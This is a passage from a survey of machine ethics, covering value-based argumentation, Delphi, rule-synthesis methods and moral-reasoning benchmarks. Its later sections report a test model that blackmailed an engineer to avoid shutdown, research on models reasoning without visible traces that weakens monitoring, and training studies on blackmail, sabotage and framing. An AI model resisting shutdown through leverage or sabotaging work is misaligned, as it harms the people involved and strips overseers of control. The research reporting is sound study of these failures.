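AR is a finite set of arguments, and "attacks" is the set of pairs (A, B) in which argument A attacks argument B. V is a set of values, val maps each argument to the value that accepting it would promote, and P is the set of audiences, each with its own ordering of V. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A). An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values.

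To find what an audience should accept, we first delete every attack that fails for that audience. We then accept the arguments that nothing attacks, discard the ones they defeat, and repeat with the rest. Bench-Capon proves that this gives exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty, unless arguments for a single value attack each other in a circle. Any other circle contains an attack by an argument for a lower-ranked value on an argument for a higher-ranked one, and deleting that attack breaks the circle.

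An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does.

### The insulin case

Bench-Capon's main example comes from a debate between two legal scholars, Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic (not the care robot of the same name), loses his insulin in an accident. Before he collapses into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

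| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | |
| B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | B |
| D: Hal need not pay, since nobody should die because they are poor | Life | C |

Suppose the audience ranks life above property. Then B's attack on A fails. D defeats C, so nothing defeats B, and the extension is {A, B, D}. Hal may take the insulin and owes Carla nothing. The audience still accepts B, which means Hal has infringed her rights, much as Ross thought a promise still counts when someone rightly breaks it.

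If the audience ranks property above life, D's attack on C fails, so C defeats B and B can't defeat A. The extension is {A, C, D}, which means Hal may take the insulin but has to compensate Carla. Since A is in both extensions, two people can agree that Hal was justified even if they disagree about whether life or property matters more. In a framework without values, D would defeat C, B would then defeat A, and Hal would have to leave the insulin alone.

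Bench-Capon then adds two arguments. E, based on property, is that poverty is no defence for theft. E attacks D, and A attacks E. F, based on life, is that Hal is endangering Carla, who needs insulin too. F attacks A, and C attacks F, because Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly.

Oddly, an audience can now accept the argument for saving Hal's life only if it ranks property above life. If life ranks first, C cannot defeat F, and F defeats A, so Hal may not take the insulin. If property ranks first, C defeats both B and F, so he may take it.

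The problem comes partly from the label on C. C is labelled as an argument about property, but whether compensation keeps Carla safe is a question about her life. Changing the label to life doesn't help, because A then fails under both orderings. With life first, D defeats C, and F still defeats A. With property first, C can no longer defeat B, and B defeats A. Relabelling an argument can therefore change the verdict on Hal even when nobody's ranking of the values has changed.

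Bench-Capon gets out of the difficulty with a fact, which is that Carla has plenty of insulin (G). G attacks F. Every audience has to rank facts above all values, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value would be wishful thinking. If someone disputes the fact, G and its denial attack each other, and each ordering has two extensions:

| | Carla has plenty of insulin | Carla does not have plenty |
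|---|---|---|
| Life first | Hal may take it and owes nothing | Hal may not take it |
| Property first | Hal may take it but must pay | Hal may take it but must pay |

*Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) discusses an earlier version of the case. In that discussion, an opponent adds that Hal cannot know how much insulin Carla has, since she may have let her stocks run down.

An audience can also care whose life is at stake. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, call an agent selfish if it puts its own interests first, and noble if it ranks the values in the usual way but, within each value, puts the other person first. If Hal is selfish, F cannot defeat A, and he does not need to check Carla's supplies.

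### From a proposed action to the arguments against it

Legal scholars supplied most of the arguments about Hal, but an artificial agent would have to find its own. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes a scheme for finding them, in which an argument for an action has the form "in circumstances R, do action A, to reach new circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V".

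For example, if a patient has refused his insulin (R), the robot should call the nurse (A) so that she comes and talks to him (S) and he takes the insulin (G), which protects his health (V). Separating S, G and V shows where there are alternatives. A phone call from his daughter might achieve the same goal, and he might agree to see the nurse for company rather than for his health.

The argument holds unless someone raises a good objection, and the scheme includes 17 critical questions for finding one. Some are about facts, such as whether the patient has missed a dose and whether other people might act in a way that changes the outcome. Others concern alternatives, side effects that demote a value, or whether the value is legitimate. An objection becomes an attacking argument and has its own value if it appeals to one.

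In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney specify when an agent can raise each objection. For example, an agent can argue that the patient has not missed a dose only if it believes so. If it doesn't know, it can argue only that he may not have missed one.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the scheme to a government that wants fewer road deaths. It can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate drivers, which costs money. The relevant values are life, freedom, the budget, and compliance with speed limits. If we assume that drivers would slow down and that this would save lives, the framework gives these results:

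| Ranking, highest first | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | Neither |
| Freedom, budget, life, compliance | Neither |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | Education |
| Life, freedom, budget, compliance | Tie between cameras and education |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon state that the third ranking leads to education, but by their own definition it cannot. The budget ranks above life, so the argument about cost defeats the argument for education. They would break the tie in favour of education because that respects privacy, although this overrides the argument about cost instead.

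An agent may also have several acceptable actions that it could carry out in sequence. Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne add a final step for this situation in *A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*. Their example is a head of department who can send students to conferences or first ask them to write papers. The head should prefer actions that leave the other options open if something goes wrong, and actions that create new opportunities, such as asking for a paper before sending the student.

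### Arguments with several values

The trouble with C suggests that an argument should be able to promote more than one value. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) allows this, but it is then unclear what ranking property above life means. It could mean that every argument for property is stronger than every argument for life. That is impossible if C promotes both, because C would have to be stronger than itself.

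Kaci and van der Torre focus on two other readings. In the first, at least one argument for property is stronger than every argument for life, and each argument otherwise ranks as high as possible. In the second, every argument for property is stronger than at least one argument for life, and each argument otherwise ranks as low as possible.

The choice between the two readings can decide whether Hal may take the insulin. One example is the version with six arguments, when C promotes both values and the audience ranks property first. On the first reading, C is among the weaker arguments because it is partly about life, so it can't defeat B, and Hal may not take the insulin. On the second, C is among the stronger arguments because it is partly about property, so it defeats B and F, and Hal may take the insulin. Someone who told a robot to put property before life would probably not realise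 that they also had to choose between these readings.

Researchers also disagree about what a value is. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (2025), examined 57 articles and found that many use the word without defining it. Among those that define it, the closest to a consensus is that values are "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Many frameworks represent values as an ordering, and some also represent how far an action promotes each one.

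Several of the articles rely on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten types of value, including security, power, benevolence and tradition. In his theory some types conflict, such as benevolence and power, while others fit well together, such as conformity and security. Many articles use only some of the ten types and so lose some of these relations, though Morgan and Wyner mention recent work that uses them all. Life and property are not on Schwartz's list, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that researchers still commonly choose a set of values to suit the problem.

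Goals are even less well defined. Most articles treat a goal as a state of affairs that the agent wants to bring about, but Morgan and Wyner find it unclear whether the agents aim at such a state or just reach it by following their values one step at a time. In one of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples, a farmer gets a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river by making whichever move best serves his values, without planning ahead. This works for the puzzle, but it would fail whenever an agent has to accept a loss now for something better later.

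### Orderings that depend on the situation

A single ordering of values may not suit every situation. Another approach, value-guided argumentation, ranks whole situations. A model of driving might contain three situations. In the most preferred, the driver drives on. In the next, there is a risk of collision and the driver brakes hard. In the least preferred, there is also a car close behind, and the driver brakes gently.

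To decide what to do, one looks for the most preferred situation that includes all the known facts. If the only known fact is the risk of collision, the driver should brake hard. If there is also a car close behind, only the last situation fits, so the driver should brake gently.

The ranking can also change as new cases arrive. New York courts used to decide lawsuits over car accidents by the law of the place where the accident happened. In 1963, after two New Yorkers crashed in Ontario, a court applied New York law because nearly everything else about the trip was connected with New York. Ranking this case above the older ones changes the model's conclusions about later accidents. However, somebody has to describe and rank the situations, and the model produces no conclusion for facts that fit none of them.

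The right ordering may also depend on who has a say in the decision. Leendert van der Torre, Beishui Liao and others designed Jiminy, an architecture that represents the norms of several stakeholders, such as a system's manufacturer, its user and the society in which it operates. Jiminy tries to settle conflicts between these norms in three steps.

Suppose a companion robot sees its owner fall, and she doesn't respond when it speaks to her. She has told it never to discuss her health with anyone. Jiminy first compares the arguments that each stakeholder's norms support separately. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines the norms. The law might require a call for help in a medical emergency, and the manufacturer's rules might classify a fall without a response as an emergency. These two norms support a call only when combined.

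If the conflict over the owner's wish for privacy remains, Jiminy uses rules about which stakeholder prevails in which context. For example, the law might prevail in emergencies and the owner at other times. These rules serve the same purpose as Bench-Capon's ordering of values. Somebody has to write them, and the manufacturer should probably not do so alone because it has an interest in the outcome.

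### Chosen orderings and learned ones

Bench-Capon's framework takes the ordering of values from the audience. *Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) also assumes a hierarchy of values, which it uses to choose between policies on farmers' use of water. GenEth instead infers from ethicists' verdicts when one duty prevails over another.

A chosen ordering is much easier to change than GenEth's principle. A patient who wants autonomy to come before health can say so, whereas changing the principle would require new verdicts. But an ordering ignores how much of each value is at stake. If life ranks above property, an argument about a tiny risk to life defeats an argument about the loss of a house, unless somebody disputes the facts. GenEth's clauses have thresholds that can prevent this.

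The verdicts used to train MedEthEx show the difference. The ethicists put autonomy first for the religious patient who refused an antibiotic, but not for the patient in denial who refused chemotherapy. If one argument in each case promotes autonomy and the other promotes health, no ordering of the two values gives both verdicts. Someone would have to add a third value, such as respect for informed choices, and rank it above health.

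The two approaches might be combined by recovering an ordering of values from past choices. Bench-Capon and Atkinson criticize frameworks without values because such frameworks can't predict a person's choices from earlier ones. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, researchers in AI and law have derived value preferences from precedents and applied them to new cases. In *Pierson v Post* (1805), for example, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson stepped in, killed it and carried it off. The court decided for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox. It thereby preferred a clear rule of ownership to encouraging useful activities such as killing vermin.

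Other decisions are ambiguous. In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), a man fired guns to scare ducks away from a pond where Keeble caught them for sale. The court decided for Keeble, but it is unclear whether this was because he was earning a living or because he was on his own land. Some researchers adopt one reading and some the other, so they attribute different preferences to the court.

Some choices don't show how a person ranks values. In the version of the insulin case with four arguments, every audience agrees that Hal may take the insulin, whether it ranks life or property higher. To learn someone's ranking, we would have to ask whether Hal should pay for the insulin.

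Experiments with the ultimatum game raise the same difficulty. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In one study that Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite, about half of the responders refused offers below 30%. A responder may refuse because the offer is insulting or because it is unequal. An offer of more than half would distinguish these motives, since only someone who ranks equality above money would refuse it.

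Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% across 15 small-scale societies. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that rankings of values based on how much people in a society cooperate and trade predicted offers and refusals very close to the observed ones. However, the researchers who ran the experiments had already suggested that cooperation and trade explained the differences, so a prediction about societies outside the study would be more convincing.

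People may also change their ranking when they see where it leads. In an example by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, Katie and Trevor have to travel to Paris. She prefers the comfort of the train, he prefers the speed of the plane, and both find travelling alone boring. If each ranks avoiding boredom first, they can travel together by train or by plane, and the framework doesn't determine which. Katie might then realise that she would rather be bored on a train than fly with Trevor. A record of her earlier choices would not have shown this preference, because she had never faced this choice.

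### Whether a ranking can justify an action

One objection is that an audience's ranking of values explains a choice without justifying it. A robot that ranks property above a stranger's life can give a valid explanation of why it let the stranger die. Kim and colleagues' complaint about verdicts applies here too, since a ranking only describes what some people prefer.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply with a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Our beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one world, so a question of fact has a right answer. When we decide what to do, we try to make the world fit our desires, and reasonable people desire different things. It isn't irrational to prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it isn't irrational to prefer equality to economic growth either.

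This is plausible for taxes but much less so for Hal. Most people would think that someone who would let Hal die to protect Carla's property had made a moral mistake, even if not a logical one. The framework can't express that judgment, because it allows any ordering of the values as long as facts come first.

Objectively acceptable arguments are a better reply. If Hal may take the insulin under every ordering of the values, we can justify this to anyone who accepts the list of arguments, whatever they value most. But "objective" means only that the conclusion holds under every ordering of the listed values. Argument A was objectively acceptable until Bench-Capon added the danger to Carla, and became so again only when he added her plentiful supply.

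People can also argue about the ranking itself. In a later development that Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe, the claim that life outranks property is also an argument, and it attacks B's attack on A. Someone who ranks property first would have to attack this claim, and could then be asked why. A user could give reasons for the ranking in this way, but eventually the reasons will run out and someone will have to accept a ranking without further argument.

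Courts deal with this by giving particular people the authority to choose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that the majority opinion of a properly appointed court should reflect the values of its society. A care home could similarly let each competent patient rank autonomy and health for decisions that affect only that patient. The decision for the patient who wants to be left alone would then follow from his own ranking, so he could no longer object that the robot had imposed somebody else's, although this would not prove his ranking correct.

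## Language models that state and apply moral rules

A patient who ranks his autonomy above his health will probably tell the robot so in ordinary words. Most of the systems described so far can't use those words until someone turns them into scores, factors or labelled arguments. A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can read them directly. It can also answer a moral question, propose a rule, and write out an argument from the rule to an action.

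With a language model, it is harder to tell whether either step, from cases to a rule or from the rule to an action, has taken place. The model may give good verdicts without any rule that a person can read, or it may state a rule that does not affect its decision.

### Delphi: 1.7 million judgments and no written rule

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on crowdworkers' judgments of short, everyday situations. Most of the crowdworkers were white, educated Americans. The resulting model, Delphi, gives a brief verdict on any situation described to it.

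Delphi handles many exceptions well. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A logic program could do the same with a rule and an exception, and a reader could see where the exception ends. Nobody can look this up in Delphi, and its answers to odd questions suggest that it sometimes applies exceptions too broadly. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make.

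Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the judgments held out of its training, while general-purpose models, including GPT-4, agreed on between 60.2% and 79.5%. Part of this lead comes from Delphi's training on the same crowd's answers. GPT-3's agreement rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt contained some examples of such answers.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first version of the work, objects that many of the judgments aren't moral ones. Delphi answered that drinking soy milk is bad for someone allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad collection of judgments by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That defence applies better to the judgment about coffee than to the one about soy milk. It also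 has a drawback, because a learner that treats all norms alike would have no basis for rejecting the reversed morals of Olson and Forbus's Inverted World.

Delphi also learned some of its judges' prejudices. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. It disagreed with only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Some of the disagreements may therefore describe how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them, and a yes or no answer doesn't show which. Delphi also gets some customs of other cultures wrong. For example, it calls eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

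### Adding written rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues expected that a system that learns from a crowd would pick up the crowd's biases. They followed Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium and built a hybrid version of Delphi that adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".

Delphi alone rates mass genocide for the greater good as neutral. Given the same description, the hybrid system paraphrases it and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi judges each part and each paraphrase. Another program infers likely consequences, which the system uses to identify which of Gert's rules apply. The system then links judgments that conflict, such as opposite verdicts on two paraphrases of the same act.

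The system must discard some of these judgments. It chooses which ones by solving a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, that is, by finding the set of verdicts that breaks the fewest or least important constraints. In this case it discards the judgments that favour the genocide and returns a negative verdict.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on extreme questions from users of a public demonstration, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. Its graph of judgments also lets a reader trace a verdict to a particular rule and change it. But many of the judgments in the graph still come from Delphi, and the rule against killing helps only if the system recognises that an act is a killing. This is easy when a question uses the word "genocide", but may be harder when it describes a plan to cut off a village's water supply.

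### Written principles from recorded preferences

Gert wrote his rules without looking at Delphi's data. A language model can also propose rules to explain people's choices, which is closer to what GenEth does. Arduin Findeis and colleagues described such a method in 2024 and named it Inverse Constitutional AI. (In this field a "constitution" is a list of written principles for a model to follow.)

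The data are pairs of replies, with a record of which reply a person preferred. A language model suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the reply that admits uncertainty". The program groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the recorded choices, and puts the best on a short list. To test the list, a language model tries to reproduce the original choices using only these principles.

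Nobody needs to define features or scores in advance, which removes the most laborious part of the Andersons' method. The resulting rules are less precise than GenEth's thresholds, which return the same verdict every time, because a model has to interpret "admits uncertainty" anew for each reply. Different lists may predict the choices equally well. If people tended to prefer longer replies, "prefer the more thorough reply" and "prefer the longer reply" might score about the same, though only the first is a principle anyone would want to defend. The list is best read as a hypothesis about the people who made the choices, who can then accept or reject it.

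### Checking a moral argument with a theorem prover

Once a model has a principle, it can write an argument from the principle to an action, but a fluent argument may have a hole in it. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, use a theorem prover to find such holes. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another.)

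The system receives premises, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them. A language model translates all three into logical formulas. The prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks that the premises don't contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction, and tries to derive the conclusion. If the derivation fails, the model receives the step that failed and revises the explanation, up to three times.

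Farjami and colleagues wanted to know whether the choice of logic matters. They wrote 103 cases, 47 of them about bioethics and the rest about general patterns of reasoning, and compared four logics:

- First-order logic has no symbol for obligation. Even the step from "you must" to "you may" needs an extra premise.
- KD is a logic of obligation and permission in which that step is built in.
- DDLE ranks situations from best to worst and can express conditional obligations, including what someone ought to do after breaking a duty.
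- DDL_CJ, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, also separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen now that someone has broken a duty.

The table gives the share of cases in which each system reached a valid explanation, using GPT-4o or an early DeepSeek model:

| Logic | All 103 cases, GPT-4o | All 103 cases, DeepSeek | Bioethics, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
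| First-order | 39.8% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| KD | 77.7% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| DDLE | 51.5% | 60.2% | 38.3% | 53.2% |
| DDL_CJ | 74.8% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 66.0% |

First-order logic did best on the ten common-sense cases, succeeding in eight or nine, and did very badly on bioethics. With the logics of obligation, the model does not have to invent basic principles about duties in each proof, but it has more ways to make mistakes. With DDL_CJ, 19.4% of DeepSeek's formulas had faulty syntax, compared with 3.9% in first-order logic.

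In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat the patient. The explanation is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the confusion undercuts it, so only the reason for treating remains.

People find this argument easy to follow, but only DDL_CJ led to a proof. In first-order logic, "is a reason for" was only a label, with nothing connecting a reason to an obligation. In DDL_CJ, the model expressed each reason as a conditional obligation. When the proof still failed, the model added a sentence saying that the obligation to promote wellbeing takes precedence if a refusal isn't autonomous. The prover then accepted the argument.

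That added sentence is a priority between reasons, like the ones Baum and colleagues' robot learns from its advisor, but here the model added it because the proof needed it. The prover can't check whether the added sentence is true or whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences.

The system also receives the conclusion in advance, and Farjami and colleagues make no claim about how anyone should decide the cases. If the model had been asked to defend withholding the treatment, it might just as readily have added the premise that even a confused refusal deserves respect. A high success rate therefore shows that a model is good at finding the missing premises of an argument, whatever its conclusion. An ethics committee that has already made a decision could use such a model to identify its own assumptions.

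A language model can also draft the rules that a system later applies. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) starts from goals and legal principles that human experts have written in plain language. For the goal of responding correctly to a sudden obstacle, a model might propose that the driver brake hard. The model merges overlapping proposals, translates them into first-order logic, and assesses which conditions are necessary or sufficient for the goal. A solver then checks for contradictions with the existing rules and violations of safety requirements.

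Rehan and colleagues have tried this on two driving scenarios. The checks should catch a new rule that contradicts an old one, but a consistent set of rules can still be bad.

### Combining many people's reasons

Farjami and colleagues check one argument at a time, but people who judge the same case often give conflicting reasons. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to combine such reasons from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum takes its official verdict from the comment with the most votes, even if its reasoning is poor.

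The system uses GPT-5.1 to record whether each commenter thinks the person caused harm, intended it, showed empathy, and apologised. GPT-5.1 also rates each comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, lack of bias, ethical principle, and fairness. For harm and intent, a comment's weight is the sum of its justification and deliberation scores, multiplied by its score for lack of bias. For empathy and apology, the ethical principle and fairness scores replace those for justification and deliberation. A solver called Z3 then looks for the set of answers to the four questions that minimises the total weight of the comments it contradicts.

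Suppose one careful commenter finds that the person caused harm and scores 5 for justification, 4 for deliberation and 5 for lack of bias. The weight is (5 + 4) × 5 = 45. Three careless commenters see no harm, and each has a weight of (2 + 1) × 3 = 9, or 27 together. Z3 outputs that there was harm, because contradicting the three commenters overrides less total weight than contradicting the one.

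Fixed rules turn the four answers into a verdict. A person who caused no unjustified harm is in the right, and one who caused harm on purpose is in the wrong. If the harm was accidental, nobody is to blame if the person showed empathy or apologised, and everybody is to blame otherwise.

Munir and colleagues applied this system to 600 heavily disputed posts. Its verdict differed from the forum's on 372 of them (62%), usually because the system was stricter. On 50 posts, its verdicts agreed with those of human reviewers 86% of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Munir and colleagues describe their reviewers as relatively homogeneous. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1's reading of 400 comments matched a human reviewer's 81% of the time.

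Because no constraint connects the four questions, Z3's best solution is the side with more weight on each one, which could be found without a solver by adding up the weights. The system is a weighted vote in which GPT-5.1 sets each voter's weight. Munir and colleagues illustrate its resistance to mobs with one expert of weight 50 against ten trolls of weight 5 each, and expect the expert to win. But the trolls' weights also add up to 50, so the vote is a tie, and an eleventh troll would make the expert lose.

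A reader who wants to contest a verdict has reason to check GPT-5.1's ratings, because a careful commenter with an unpopular view loses influence if the model wrongly rates the view as biased. Weighting comments by the quality of their reasons may still be a good idea.

### How well models reason about dilemmas in writing

A model that weighs other people's reasons should be able to reason well itself. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests this by scoring a model's reasoning rather than its verdict, since thoughtful people can reach different conclusions about a dilemma. In some of its 1,000 scenarios, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the AI system itself must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

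Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these scenarios, at least 20 for each. Another language model then judged which criteria each answer met. The averages below are for the "thinking traces" of 14 models from 2025, that is, the working that a model writes before its final answer:

| What the criteria cover | Share met |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
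| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The models were weakest at weighing considerations, the step that the Andersons' clauses and Horty's priorities make explicit. Models with high scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge did no better here than others.

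The figures may make the models look worse than they are. Experts' own best essays on 30 of the scenarios averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on the benchmark's overall score, out of a possible 1. Few writers would think of everything on a list of 20 or more points. The judging model's judgments also differed from those of human graders fairly often.

A smaller set of 150 scenarios comes closer to testing deduction, because the model has to reason from a moral theory it is given. Models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotle's ethics of virtue and 56.7% on a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. If a hospital gave a model its code of ethics, the model might apply some kinds of principle better than others.

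### Whether the written reasons produce the decision

A model may write good reasoning without acting on it. *MOREBENCH* compared the quality of models' reasoning traces with the quality of their final answers. After a correction for length, models with better traces tended to give better answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and could have been due to chance. Without the correction, it was 0.21. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that models act on their reasoning, since a capable model might write good traces and good answers without basing the answers on the traces.

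Sometimes the written reasons seem to match the decision, but the reasons themselves are faulty. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote the reasoning of a model in a fictional test. The model was about to be shut down and had learned that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It wrote that using this as leverage could be considered blackmail, called the matter an ethical grey area, and decided to do it anyway because a shutdown would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal. The model stated the moral objection but gave it too little weight. An overseer who read this reasoning in time could have intervened.

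That safeguard may be getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. These findings aren't about moral decisions in particular, but a model that can work out an answer without writing down its reasoning can also resolve a moral dilemma that way and add the reasons afterwards.

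We can test a language model by changing the case, since it has no clause that we could remove, as we could with the care robot. In a trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. If a model writes that it would divert the tram to save more lives, its answer should change when we swap the numbers and stay the same when we replace the lever with a button.

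In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 54 moral prompts and used a tool that describes in words what each active neuron responds to. Only about 5% of the neurons that the tool picked out had descriptions related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third on the tool's list for trolley problems and ninth for more general moral questions. Other prominent neurons responded to the setting of the story, such as the mechanism for diverting the tram.

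Dasdan and colleagues warn against concluding that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers. A neuron's description doesn't reveal how much influence it has, and moral reasoning could be spread over neurons with other labels. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity and observe the output give better evidence of influence. Dasdan and colleagues cite one in which researchers found directions in several models' activity that correspond to moral concerns, and changed the models' answers by pushing the activity along them. So moral concepts inside a model can affect what it does, but this doesn't establish whether the reasons given in a particular answer produced that answer.

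*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's internal activity in words, which may help an auditor check the reasons the model wrote. A mismatch between the description and those reasons would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the description could be wrong. The therapy assistant described earlier avoids part of the problem because its moral module limits what the assistant may do, whatever reasons the language model writes.

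### Training on reasons and principles

Developers can also try to train a model to act on its principles. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
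|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on conversations in which the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that was more similar to the tests.

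Training on advice also generalized better to separate audits of the model's behaviour, where the model trained this way did best in the overall misbehaviour category. Training directly on cases like the tests didn't improve the audit results, so it mostly taught the model to pass the tests.

The advice also consists of examples, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate rules from examples. The content of the replies seems to be what matters. Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and when they skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so the reasons in them may not account for the whole difference.

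Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and explains the rules it does set. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand a situation well enough to construct such rules itself. To teach models the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues trained them on documents about it and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the models' rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than its wording.

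Other results suggest shallower learning. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though the name shouldn't matter to someone who understood why sabotage is wrong.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a method can generalize better than other methods and still generalize poorly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

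A clause that GenEth has learned can apply where it shouldn't, as with the driver who swerves to avoid a child. A principle that a language model has learned can instead fail to apply where it should, and reading the written principle won't reveal this. For example, nobody could tell from Claude's constitution that a different name makes the model more likely to sabotage research.

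## The trade-off between transparency and flexibility

Anyone can read GenEth's driving principle in a minute, but it covers only the duties that an ethicist has entered. A language model can respond to almost anything a person can describe, but if it follows a rule, nobody can read it. Designers may have to choose between an agent people can understand and one that can handle the unexpected, depending on what people need to understand and what the agent has to handle.

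### A reminder in front of visitors

Suppose a care-home resident has friends visiting when her antidepressant is due. If the eldercare robot reminds her aloud, her friends will learn that she takes it. None of the robot's seven duties concerns privacy and none of its ten perceptions concerns visitors, so it scores the reminder as if she were alone, and goes ahead.

When she complains, the staff can look for the fault in several places. A transparent rule lets them read its ten clauses, and a transparent derivation lets them see that clause 8 put reminding first because no other action honoured the robot's commitment. To find out why the visitors made no difference, they also need transparent scoring, which the separate decision tree does before any clause applies.

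Flexibility also covers several abilities. The robot could add a new feature, such as privacy. It could respond to context using the features it already has, for instance by scoring a missed dose as more harmful when the drug is insulin. It could accept correction when a nurse says a decision was wrong. Or it could fit more data, such as thousands of verdicts from people who don't always agree.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. GenEth can add new features but cannot learn from inconsistent verdicts, while the genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues handles inconsistent verdicts well but cannot add features. Alcaraz and colleagues also point out that GenEth treats all considerations as one type, whereas their model distinguishes reasons from the facts that modify them. But they concede that GenEth produces principles in a logical language and their model does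 not. Both methods are fairly transparent, so even among readable methods, transparency and flexibility do not trade off along a single scale.

### The argument for a trade-off

The argument is that a readable rule needs a small, fixed vocabulary, but what matters morally is open-ended, so such a rule will leave out something that matters.

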